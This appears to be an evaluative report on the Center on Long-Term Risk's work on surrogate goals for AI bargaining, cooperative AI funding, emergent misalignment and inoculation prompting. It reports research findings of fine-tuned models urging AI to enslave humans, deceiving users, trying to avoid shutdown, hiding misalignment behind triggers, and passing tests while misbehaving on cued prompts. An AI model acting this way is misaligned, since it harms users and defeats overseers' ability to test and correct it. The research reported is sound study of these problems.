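| Staff have heard of the idea | A talk or meeting at the company on this subject | A talk at OpenAI in 2020, on a topic CLR did not specify |
| Staff discuss it among themselves | An internal document, or an account by someone who took part | Nothing |
| The company tests it on models | Results from a team at the company | Tests by outside researchers |
| The company writes it into a policy or model specification | The text | Nothing |
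| The company uses it in training | A description of the training, with tests of the model before and after | Nothing |
| It works in real bargaining | Records of threats moving to the surrogate while concessions stay the same | Nothing |

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did not say whether its talk at OpenAI covered surrogate goals. The topic would have fitted CLR's main theme in 2020, which was coordination between AI developers to prevent bargaining failures.

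In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) started to evaluate surrogate goals seriously. It listed them alongside other possible interventions, such as preventing AI systems from acquiring a preference for conflict, and planned to use its evaluations to decide which to develop further. So five years after Baumann's proposal, CLR was still working out whether it wanted companies to adopt surrogate goals at all. That caution was appropriate for an idea that could backfire, but it means that the lack of uptake before then is weak evidence about how persuasive CLR was.

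By the end of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had begun to draft policies for AI companies. It planned to turn them into "fully fleshed-out, concrete, practical asks" during 2026, with advice from contacts at the companies, and held a workshop on the proposals in February. According to CLR, outside participants stressed that it should clarify the concepts further and test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. CLR then rewrote its agenda.

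The April agenda is more modest than the 2025 plan. DiGiovanni intends to write a "pitch" asking technical staff at AI companies to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort. He does not want to push for demanding or far-reaching changes at this stage, and thinks asking companies not to rule SPIs out is less controversial than asking them to prioritise SPIs.

CLR's updates from December 2025 and summer 2026 mention no company that has adopted a surrogate goal or any other SPI. A company might have done so privately, but CLR would have good reason to tell donors if one had. It did tell them that Anthropic had studied inoculation prompting, a training technique from CLR's other agenda.

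Small requests are easier for companies to grant, but they may achieve less. DiGiovanni suggests, for example, that companies put good explanations of SPIs into their training data. A company could do this in an afternoon, and it might not change how the company's models bargain.

### Teaching language models a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models. They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that David, a restaurant owner, pay for a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about him, and in the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Every scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple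 pizzas.

A model with a well-made surrogate goal should give in to the threat of burning money exactly as often as the original model gave in to the ordinary threat. It should still ignore the pizzas. The researchers tried four ways of achieving this:

- a simple prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, so that the model responds to both kinds of threat alike;
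- a three-step procedure, in which the model decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then responds to the new version in a separate conversation;
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate conversation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less inclined to give in. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model that makes the decision never sees the surrogate threat, so it has no reason to respond differently.

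For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and estimated the squared difference between the two probabilities of giving in. Squaring prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. A model that gave in 30 percentage points too often in half the scenarios and 30 points too rarely in the rest would have an average error of zero but a mean squared difference of 0.09.

They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for some reason other than a threat, such as a bush fire. They worried that a model might start to protect banknotes for their own sake, perhaps by campaigning against artists who burn them.

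| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Approximate change in behaviour where there is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | Over 10 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step procedure | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

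The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model more often refused to answer, while GPT-4's scores held up. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on these scores. Overall, the researchers favour the three-step procedure.

These results are encouraging, but the models are old. The researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024 on GPT-3.5, and newer models might follow a simple prompt much better. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step procedure produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

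The models' original behaviour was also a problem. In early trials some models seemed never to give in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers had to write more elaborate prompts before the models showed any sensible behaviour that could be carried over to surrogate threats. A company would have to solve the same problem first, because an agent that responds foolishly to ordinary threats will respond the same way to surrogate ones.

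A more serious limitation is that the experiments had nobody in Alice's position. The researchers wrote the threats in advance, so they could test whether the agent concedes as often as before, but not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. They suggest that future work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

The responses were also simpler than in most real disputes, because the model could only give in or refuse. A real agent might answer hostile adverts with its own positive campaign, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

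CLR funded one researcher's work on the project. OpenAI contributed credits for using its models, Anthropic gave the researchers free access, and CLR covered any other computing costs. The companies' support does not show that either was interested in surrogate goals for its own systems.

CLR's latest tests check whether models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs later, or reason badly about SPIs. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes how he plans to run the tests and what he would count as unambiguously bad. He expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. A few striking examples could help persuade a company's safety team, but they would not show whether models are improving. To measure improvement, CLR would need to give each new model the same prompts and report all the results.

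### Would AI systems use SPIs anyway?

If SPIs are good for everyone involved, advanced AI systems may work this out for themselves. DiGiovanni agrees that they will probably use SPIs by default, though he does not think it overwhelmingly likely. Some of CLR's own research also supports this view. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, studies agents that choose computer programs to bargain for them. According to the summary in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, the main result is that agents that are transparent enough to one another have their own incentives to avoid catastrophic bargaining failures.

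This affects how much credit CLR could claim. Suppose AI systems would use SPIs in 90% of dangerous negotiations anyway, and a company policy inspired by CLR raises this to 93%. An observer would see SPIs working almost everywhere, but only three of every 93 uses would be due to CLR. Those three could still justify the whole effort if each prevented a disaster.

DiGiovanni's case for working on SPIs is that early AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might rule SPIs out by mistake. For example, two AIs might each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before finding out that the other has done the same, and neither successor could then back down.

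A sensible safety rule, such as forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, could have a similar effect. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, and thinks the added risk would be minimal. A company might reasonably hesitate, since the AI itself would have to judge whether its new goal qualified and whether all humans were out of reach.

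So a company's most valuable step might be to leave a clause out of a policy or add an exception to one. Anyone counting companies that mention SPIs would probably miss either.

### How promoting SPIs could undermine them

CLR wrote in 2025 that it had been studying when efforts to promote SPIs "might actually undermine SPIs". One risk is that an agent that expects an SPI to soften any conflict may demand more than it otherwise would, much as insurance can make people careless. This is dangerous if the other side turns out not to use SPIs.

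Suppose bargaining normally fails 10% of the time and each failure does 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10. An agent adopts an SPI that removes the harm whenever the other side uses it too, but the agent also becomes bolder, and bargaining now fails 15% of the time. The expected harm falls to 7.5 if half of the agent's counterparts use the SPI, but rises to 12 if only a fifth do. In this example, the SPI reduces expected harm only if more than a third of counterparts use it, so the first company to adopt it could make things worse.

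The obvious remedy is for agents to keep their demands the same. DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of this condition. Participation independence requires an agent to demand what it would have demanded if its counterpart had refused to use the SPI. Foreknowledge independence requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its counterpart would refuse. An agent that asks for 60% whether or not its counterpart uses the SPI, but would have asked for 50% if it had known of a refusal in advance, meets only the first condition.

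Foreknowledge independence is related to an objection by Kovařík, who has argued that the usual framing of surrogate goals is unrealistic because it compares what happens with and without the surrogate goal only from the moment Alice makes her threat, as if everything before then would be the same. People who know that surrogate goals are coming may behave differently long before anyone makes a threat. Oesterheld has raised a similar concern about planning to hand his resources to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years. It would be a problem if knowing this changed many of his decisions in the meantime. A company in this position might take fewer precautions against threats or pick more fights.

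One reply is to adopt the surrogate goal first and make the other bargaining decisions afterwards. An agent that already cares about burnt money has something to lose from threats to burn it, so it has no reason to make reckless demands. This works only if the other decisions are still open when the agent adopts the goal, so it fails if a company trains its AI for years, settles its main commitments and then adds a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni treats it as an open question whether foreknowledge independence is necessary, and has made answering it one of CLR's priorities.

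Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the justification for his own idea. An SPI is better for everyone than some default way of bargaining, but it is not necessarily better than every other option. For example, Bob might do better still with an agent that never gives in to threats, and then he would have no reason to choose the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) try to close this gap by finding changes that improve on any strategy the agents might have started with, so that the improvement does not depend on a particular default. Their results assume, among other things, that agents can verify how the others would have behaved in different circumstances.

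The theory is still changing. DiGiovanni writes that one of the algorithms in the 2024 paper needs reworking because it offers the other side an unconditional fallback and so invites exploitation. The fix looks straightforward, but a company that had built the published version into its systems would also have adopted the flaw.

A company that adopts a surrogate goal could test it against other AI agents that can choose between real and surrogate threats. It could publish how often those agents chose each, how often its own agent gave in, and whether its own agent demanded more than it had before. If the other agents kept making real threats, the surrogate goal would not be protecting anyone, even if the company had written it into its policy and trained its models on it.

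## Influence on cooperative AI and mainstream AI safety research

CLR also tries to influence what other researchers work on. It has plausibly succeeded in two fields: cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, and research on the personas of language models. Researchers outside CLR now do far more work in both fields than CLR could do by itself. This is progress for CLR only if it helped bring about the work and the work is relevant to s-risks.

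### Who started cooperative AI

Cooperative AI takes its name and programme from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which Allan Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, prepared for a NeurIPS workshop. They proposed to build machines with the abilities cooperation requires, such as understanding others and making commitments, and to build tools that help groups of people and machines cooperate.

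In 2021 the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), the funder of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation and gave $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a new laboratory, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), under Vincent Conitzer. CERR acted partly on CLR's advice, and the two commitments together were about ten times CLR's budget for that year. Three CLR employees set up the foundation, joined by Lewis Hammond, a 2021 CLR summer fellow who is now its research director.

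CLR had some influence, but its share of the credit is harder to determine because the foundation needed a research programme, money and people to set it up. If all three were necessary, Dafoe's group, CERR and CLR could each truthfully say that the field would have lost $15 million without them, and their claims would add up to $45 million.

CLR can judge its influence by comparing what CERR did with what it would have done without CLR's advice. If there was a 60% chance that CERR would have made the $15 million commitment anyway, the advice moved $6 million into cooperative AI on average. But CERR would otherwise have spent that money on something else, and since it turned to CLR for advice, it might well have funded research aimed directly at s-risks. The advice helped only if cooperative AI was the better use of the money. CLR has not published an estimate of the probability or of what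 CERR would have funded instead.

The researchers who founded the field would probably have continued studying cooperation anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation's website lists Dafoe and Thore Graepel, both of Google DeepMind, as trustees, and two more DeepMind researchers, Joel Leibo and Edward Hughes, as advisers. CLR's most plausible contribution was to help people outside DeepMind get funding for this work sooner.

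The foundation names Macroscopic Ventures as the source of its $15 million. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Cooperative AI Foundation* (2023) lists the funder as Polaris, formerly CERR. These seem to be names for the same funder at different times, so donors should not count CERR's early support for CLR and Macroscopic's later support as two independent endorsements. Jesse Clifton, CLR's former executive director, is now a grantmaker at Macroscopic and a trustee of the foundation.

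### What the foundation has funded

*Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) describes the foundation's work in 2024. The foundation awarded £657,000 in new grants, chose 16 PhD fellows from 150 applicants and ran a contest for cooperative AI agents that attracted 878 submissions. It also took part in consultations on the European Union's code of practice for AI. Tilli acknowledges that this is mostly a list of activities, and that it is too early to judge their long-term impact.

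The grants are better evidence of whether the field still concerns catastrophic conflict. By December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed twelve grants. The nine listed in dollars total about $2.7 million. Only one of the twelve descriptions mentions catastrophe. It describes a $500,000 grant to FOCAL, which studies how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems". Other grants fund research on how people judge whether an agent is helping or hindering, how to combine a group's preferences, and how self-interested agents develop norms for sharing resources.

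Some of this work could still help reduce s-risks. A $450,000 project on negotiation between language models and people also covers deception, and researchers could use its methods to study threats. But a donor who wanted to prevent AI systems from torturing hostages would not have chosen most of these projects. They look like a reasonable portfolio for a foundation whose mission is to make AI more cooperative "for the benefit of all", a much broader aim than CLR's.

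The foundation judges a grant partly by whether the work is likely to happen anyway. Its grant to Jakob Foerster's laboratory at Oxford paid for a first postdoctoral researcher, which sped up an existing plan to expand. Michael Wellman's group at Michigan and a colleague received $347,424 in 2024, but CLR's fund had already supported research under Wellman in 2021. Both grants may have been worthwhile, but they expanded research that was already under way.

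The foundation's policy on "differential progress" is closer to CLR's concerns. An AI system that can bind itself to keep a promise may also be able to bind itself to carry out a threat. The foundation therefore wants to favour abilities that raise welfare in many settings over those that are equally useful for coercion. CLR was trying to clarify this concept in 2021 and hoped that the foundation would use the results. This overlap is a better sign of CLR's intellectual influence than the size of the field, although the foundation's other founders could easily have seen the problem themselves.

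### The $10 million fund

In June 2026 the foundation announced a fund of up to $10 million with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA, supported by Google.org. Google DeepMind wrote in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that work over the past decade had focused on making individual models more capable and safe. The partners now want research on the risks that arise when agents deployed by many different people and companies interact.

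The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, a notice for its researchers, describes the funding call's topics as emergent behaviour, collective risks and problems of coordination. These include catastrophic conflict, but also many ordinary failures. Projects on extortion between AI systems and on shopping agents that accidentally drive up prices would both qualify. Applications closed in August. Once the partners announce the awards, anyone can count how many concern threats, commitments or failed bargaining.

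CLR's share of the credit for this fund must be small. According to another notice for applicants, the Technion's *Schmidt Sciences*, three recent papers inspired the call, the first being Google DeepMind's own *Distributional AGI Safety*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* instead cites Dafoe and colleagues (2021) and Hammond and colleagues (2025). CLR has some connection to the 2025 paper through Hammond's career. But companies have begun to deploy large numbers of agents, and their safety teams would have had to think about how these agents interact even without CLR.

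The foundation's grants to CLR itself may be the most relevant to s-risks. They supported CLR's unpublished experiments on whether AI models become spiteful when trained on zero-sum games, and helped pay for its work on inoculation prompting.

### From insecure code to malice

CLR's reputation in mainstream AI safety comes largely from a discovery in early 2025. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and five colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and does not warn the user. They used about 6,000 examples for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming.

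The fine-tuned models sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and deceived users. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk includes a later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, in its list of research. According to that version, some models gave misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases, though the same model often behaved normally.

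The intention that the examples implied seemed to matter more than the code. When the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the models did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers could also train a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared, which hid the misalignment from anyone who did not know the trigger.

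Mia Taylor and four colleagues followed this up in *School of Reward Hacks*. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly. They fine-tuned models on more than a thousand harmless examples of this, such as gaming the marking scheme for a poem. After this training, GPT-4.1 wrote fantasies about becoming a dictator, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered the evidence preliminary because the tasks were short and artificial.

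Training on even harmless opinions can have this effect. Anders Cairns Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other matters. The model then gave misaligned answers to the original study's questions 15.9% of the time.

OpenAI soon took up the discovery in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), which credits Betley and colleagues in its first paragraph. The researchers reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also produced it through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of example answers. When they rewarded real coding models for hacking tests, however, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

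They then looked inside GPT-4o for the cause. Using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful training. They strengthened each in turn to see whether the original model would misbehave. The ten with the strongest effect included one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models also wrote in their private reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy".

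Researchers at a leading AI company clearly took up the paper, repeating the experiment and building on it within months. But only one of the paper's eight authors, Warncke, was a CLR employee at the time, though Tan joined later that year. Owain Evans, the paper's last author, leads the group Truthful AI and also co-wrote the reward-hacking paper. His group might well have made the discovery without CLR.

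### A vaccine against bad habits

CLR has a much stronger claim to inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to teach a model one trait from its training examples without teaching it another. The test used maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on them normally learned both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model answered new questions in English but often still used capitals.

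They attribute this to surprise. If the instruction already asks for Spanish, the model gives a Spanish answer a high probability, so training changes its general behaviour less. Capitals are still improbable, so the model learns to use them.

The same technique works against emergent misalignment. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to examples of insecure code, the model still learned to write insecure code but almost never became broadly malicious. A similar instruction that mentioned no fault in the code had no such benefit. This supports their explanation, because the benefit depended on describing the unwanted behaviour.

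In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that concurrent and follow-up work by Anthropic found inoculation prompting effective against reward hacking and the misalignment it causes. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's own work, that the company has used the method in training its production models. No company is known to have used surrogate goals in this way.

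Dubiński and colleagues also found a serious weakness in inoculation prompting. A model trained this way can pass the standard tests but misbehave when later given a prompt similar to the one used in training, even one with the opposite meaning. Training the model on its own answers, or on examples that include written reasoning, reduced the problem without removing it. These conditions are closer to Anthropic's, so the risk at Anthropic may be lower than in the simplest experiments.

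Other remedies had the same flaw. Wang and colleagues had restored a misaligned model to good behaviour with about 200 harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 harmless examples and still found misaligned answers when the questions contained cues related to code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data for GPT-4o was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of the time when it had to format its answer as code.

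Tan, by then at CLR, co-wrote this critique, and other CLR researchers have published work on the same weakness. CLR deserves credit for looking for faults in its own most successful technique. The weakness also matters when judging Anthropic's uptake, because a company could adopt the technique, see its test results improve and miss the misbehaviour that remains.

### Why concurrent discovery reduces the credit

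CLR's part in these papers varies a great deal:

| Work | Authors | Authors at CLR |
|---|---|---|
| Original emergent misalignment paper | 8 | 1 (Warncke) |
| *School of Reward Hacks* | 5 | 1 (Taylor, the first author) |
| Tan and colleagues | 7 | 6 |
| Dubiński and colleagues | 5 | 1 (Tan) |

Author lists are a crude guide to who did the work, but the difference between one in eight and six in seven is large enough to matter. CLR's claim to credit is weakest for the discovery itself. It is strongest for the technique, but Tan and colleagues mention concurrent work on the same idea by Wichers and others, who tested inoculation on small open models, and by Azarbal and others, who used a similar method in reinforcement learning.

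Without CLR's work, Anthropic could presumably have learned about inoculation from these researchers or from its own staff. If they worked independently of CLR, its work made the basic idea available sooner only by the time between the papers. CLR's additional experiments still had some value, and a company may also trust a technique sooner when several teams report that it works.

Concurrent discovery also lowers what donors should expect from CLR's next paper in the area. Suppose the chance that another group finds a given idea is the same every month, and that on average this takes *m* months. The probability that it happens within *t* months is

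$$P = 1 - e^{-t/m}$$

In a crowded field, *m* might be 6 months, and in a neglected one 60. Another group would have a 15.4% chance of publishing within a month of CLR in the crowded field and a 1.7% chance in the neglected one. A donor who thought the two equally likely and then saw a second paper within a month should be about 90% confident that the field is crowded. The expected lead of CLR's next idea would fall from 33 months to about 11.

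The field has since become more crowded. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a "convergent literature" in which several groups reached the idea of personas by studying models' internal activity. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn, traces persona features to stories about villains and domination in models' training text. Strengthening single features made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

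The original discovery may deserve more counterfactual credit than the technique. Few people would have thought to ask a model trained on bad code about its wishes for humanity, so another group might have taken years to find the effect. But someone could also have found it quickly by accident, since many companies fine-tune models and then test them.

### Are malicious personas a special concern for s-risks?

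The case for the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) involvement rests on the research's relevance to s-risks as well as on whether others would have made the same discoveries. In CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, Warncke argues that if an AI system ends up with the wrong goals, it is better for it to be indifferent to people than to want to hurt them. Powerful humans with sadistic or spiteful traits have caused great suffering, and a powerful AI system with such traits could bring about something "significantly worse than destruction of all value". He concludes that studying how malicious personas arise is more relevant to s-risks than other research agendas in AI safety.

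Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction may regard an indifferent AI system that kills everyone and a sadistic one that does the same as equally bad failures. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has a reason to care about the difference, because the sadistic system might instead keep its victims alive to make them suffer. A method that reliably made failed systems indifferent could therefore be very valuable to CLR even if it did not make failure less likely.

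However, most of the published research does not separate these failures. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows an intention to harm or control humans or promotes anything illegal or unethical. One of their examples is a model that suggests robbing a bank when someone needs money quickly. Their categories of test questions include health, dangerous activities and the desire for power, but not cruelty. A technique could therefore halve the misalignment score by stopping bad financial advice, without reducing any sadism.

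On a less flattering reading, this is ordinary alignment research that many others would do. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) makes a broader case for it when addressing the wider AI safety community. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, by CLR's Warncke, Maxime Riché and Tan, says that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both extinction risk and s-risks. One commenter called it an "obviously useful research agenda" and said that their own group was working on it too. The comment supports the value of the research, but the overlap suggests that CLR's counterfactual impact is smaller.

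Both readings may be right about different parts of the work. Other groups have strong reasons to find out why models turn broadly malicious, because such behaviour embarrasses companies and endangers users. They have less reason to study whether competitive games make a model spiteful, or whether a model that punishes cheats will punish them more than necessary. CLR's unpublished experiments on spite address questions of this kind, and are probably a better reason to support its personas research than anything OpenAI has cited.

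There is also a risk that none of this will apply to the systems CLR worries about. Warncke, Riché and Tan admit that much more powerful AI may have a character unlike any human's, or heavy reinforcement learning may determine its behaviour whatever persona it starts with. They describe the agenda as "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. This is reasonable, since CLR can only experiment on today's models.

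### A plan to become known

Taylor and Tristan Cook wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) *2025 Plans* in February 2025, the month the emergent misalignment paper appeared. They wanted CLR to be known by the end of the year as a leader in one area of research that was particularly likely to be relevant to s-risks. Most of its research effort would go into an "externally legible empirical agenda", meaning experiments on language models that outsiders could understand and value.

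They had practical reasons. Many promising technical measures against s-risks depend on AI companies, government safety institutes and other safety researchers. A small charity unknown to them may struggle to get a meeting, let alone change how a company trains its models. By running experiments, CLR's staff would also learn how current systems work and have something to collaborate on. An organisation that wants to propose safe Pareto improvements to a company next year could sensibly start by publishing work that the company would find useful now.

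The plan listed three possible topics: personas, the behaviour of models in long interactions with one another, and using AI to help with strategic research. CLR would choose between them based on tractability, fit with the team, and opportunities to collaborate with outsiders. These criteria did not include relevance to s-risks, though CLR had presumably considered it when drawing up the list.

These criteria favour topics that other people already want to work on, since a topic with many possible collaborators usually has many possible competitors. CLR expected the third topic to be more neglected than AI companies' efforts to build research engineers, and the second was closest to its long-standing concern with conflict, but it chose personas. This may have been right, given what its staff had just helped to discover, but a group seeking only recognition would have made the same choice.

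The plan went fairly well by its own standard. OpenAI had built on one paper, and Anthropic was working on a technique that CLR had helped to develop. *Nature* has since published a version of the original discovery. However, if reputation is a target, it is as subject to Goodhart's law as a count of papers, and the easiest way to keep a reputation is to continue the kind of work that earned it.

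CLR's publications so far in 2026 give this worry some support. Its research page lists nine items on personas, at least three of which examine or refine inoculation prompting. None of the nine summaries mentions spite, sadism or punitiveness, whereas in 2023 CLR published a post on how to make AI systems less likely to be spiteful. But the summaries are short, and the spite experiments remain unpublished. CLR also said in its summer update that it had narrowed the agenda to malevolent personas, which is the change one would hope to see if the earlier papers were a way of gaining skill and access.

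The next two years should make it clearer which explanation is right. If CLR chooses its topics for relevance, its papers should start to measure cruelty and spite separately from general misbehaviour, even if fewer people cite them, and it should leave further improvements to inoculation prompting to the many groups that can now make them. If it chooses them for legibility, it will probably keep publishing on whatever safety researchers are discussing that year and include a paragraph on s-risks in its appeals to donors.

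CLR's use of its new contacts would be even more informative. Suppose an AI company starts testing its models for spite, and the employee responsible says she learned of the problem from CLR and had heard of it from nobody else. This would show that CLR's reputation had helped its own mission, which OpenAI's interest in emergent misalignment does not show. CLR could report each such case with the company's permission, along with the number of times it asked a company for such a test without success.

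## Whether more influence means less expected suffering

If its new contacts help the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) get its ideas into AI companies, expected suffering will fall only if those ideas do more good than harm. CLR expressed this doubt about its own ideas in its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, which described its best candidate interventions as "either indirect" or "non-robust".

An indirect intervention, such as building capacity, puts someone in a better position to act later. A non-robust one might reduce s-risks directly, but the case for it could easily turn out to be wrong. Both limitations are reasons to do more research. That is a sensible position for a young field, but an organisation could hold it for decades, producing papers and trained researchers whether or not it was getting closer to an intervention it could safely carry out.

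Some staff had also begun to study decision-making under deep uncertainty, meaning how to choose when nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on the outcomes. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), this followed extensive discussions of how efforts to shape the long-term future could do great unintended harm. One idea that CLR first treated as a distinct area that year illustrates the concern. It was to roughly shape AI agents' values so that the agents would at least bargain cooperatively, even if their other goals were wrong. Such agents might avoid a catastrophic war with each other, but they might also find it easier to work together against people.

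### A model of size and direction

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company adopts an idea with probability 0.2. An adopted idea removes 10 units of suffering with probability 0.55 and adds 10 units with probability 0.45. With *u* for the probability of uptake and *p* for the probability that an adopted idea helps, the expected reduction in suffering is

$$R = 10u\,[\,p-(1-p)\,] = 10u\,(2p-1)$$

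| | Probability of uptake | Probability that an adopted idea helps | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Uptake doubles | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| The idea is more likely to help | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| The idea is as likely to harm as to help | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Probabilities of help and harm swapped | 0.2 | 0.45 | −0.2 |
| Swapped, and uptake doubles | 0.4 | 0.45 | −0.4 |

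Doubling uptake raises the expected benefit exactly as much as making the idea five percentage points more likely to help. Making it five points less likely to help removes the benefit entirely, and nobody can estimate to within five points the probability that a change in how AI systems bargain will reduce suffering over the next million years. If the true probabilities of helping and harming are the other way round, each new company that adopts the idea makes the expected outcome worse, though the organisation's annual review would look just as good.

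Companies probably pick ideas that improve their products or their results on safety tests, not necessarily ones that reduce suffering. If they did tend to pick ideas that reduce suffering, uptake could be a clue to whether an idea raises or lowers expected suffering.

The example also assumes that harm and benefit are equally large. If a harmful idea adds 13 units instead of 10, the expected reduction at the starting point becomes an expected increase of 0.07 units. An organisation therefore needs to know how large the harm could be, as well as how likely it is.

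Finding out the direction in advance can be worth more than wider influence. Suppose CLR could assess each idea before promoting it, that its verdict is right with probability *a* whether the idea is good or bad, and that it promotes only the ideas that pass. With uptake at 0.2, the expected reduction becomes

$$R = 2\,[\,0.55a - 0.45(1-a)\,] = 2\,(a-0.45)$$

An assessment that is right 55% of the time adds nothing. At 65% it is worth as much as doubling uptake without any assessment, at 70% it gives 0.5 units, and a perfect assessment gives 1.1. This is a strong argument for research into which interventions are safe, provided that someone can do it with better than 55% accuracy.

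### How good ideas could backfire

Research on preventing threats could do harm by drawing attention to them, since a paper on the subject has to describe which threats would be effective and against whom. It is plausible that someone who wants the power to make such threats would learn from the paper. It is speculative that this reader would also control an AI system able to carry out a threat on an astronomical scale, and that the paper would help them more than it helped everyone trying to stop them. CLR takes the possibility seriously enough to leave much of its research unpublished.

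Work on aligning AI with human values may also increase suffering by turning some complete failures into near misses. An AI system with goals unrelated to people might kill everyone, but it would have little reason to create beings that suffer. A system with almost the right values would value minds and might create vast numbers of them. If it had one important thing wrong, such as what those minds should experience, the result could be far worse than extinction.

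Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a near miss produces 100 units of suffering and any other outcome produces 1:

| | Before alignment research | After alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| AI has the right values | 40% | 50% |
| Near miss | 5% | 8% |
| AI has unrelated goals | 55% | 42% |
| Expected suffering | 5.95 | 8.92 |

Success becomes considerably more likely, but expected suffering rises by half. If the research had instead cut near misses from 5% to 4%, expected suffering would have fallen. The change in expected suffering depends on the probability of a near miss, the smallest number in the table, which a count of successful alignment techniques leaves out.

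This risk is much more speculative than the danger of publicity. It requires an AI system to have nearly correct values with one part wrong, and nobody has yet seen a system powerful enough to cause astronomical suffering fail in any way. Emergent misalignment, in which a little bad training made helpful models malicious rather than merely useless, may be the closest laboratory example, but those models only wrote text. AI companies would also still try to align their systems if everyone worried about s-risks stopped helping them, so CLR has to decide whether to change how companies do this, for instance by asking for designs in which a small error cannot reverse an AI's goals.

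Complacency is the most ordinary of these mechanisms. A company adopts a safety technique, its models do better on tests, and it deploys them sooner or checks them less carefully. Inoculation prompting could have this effect, because models trained with it can pass standard tests and still misbehave on other prompts. Safe Pareto improvements pose a similar risk if they make agents bargain more boldly. Carelessness makes accidents more likely, but a further argument is needed to show that those accidents would involve astronomical suffering.

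### Strategic readiness

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) calls its research on when and how to intervene robustly "strategic readiness". When CLR introduced this agenda in early 2025, it expected to use scenario planning, models of what an intervention would do under different conditions, and "nearcasting", which means reasoning about powerful AI as if it were to arrive soon, in a world much like today's.

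CLR has published little of this work, but DiGiovanni's short memo from November 2025, *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, gives the main distinctions. He calls an intervention robust to the extent that the argument for it does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, including undiscovered ways it could backfire. He credits Anni Leskelä with the framework, which divides robustness into outcome robustness and implementation robustness.

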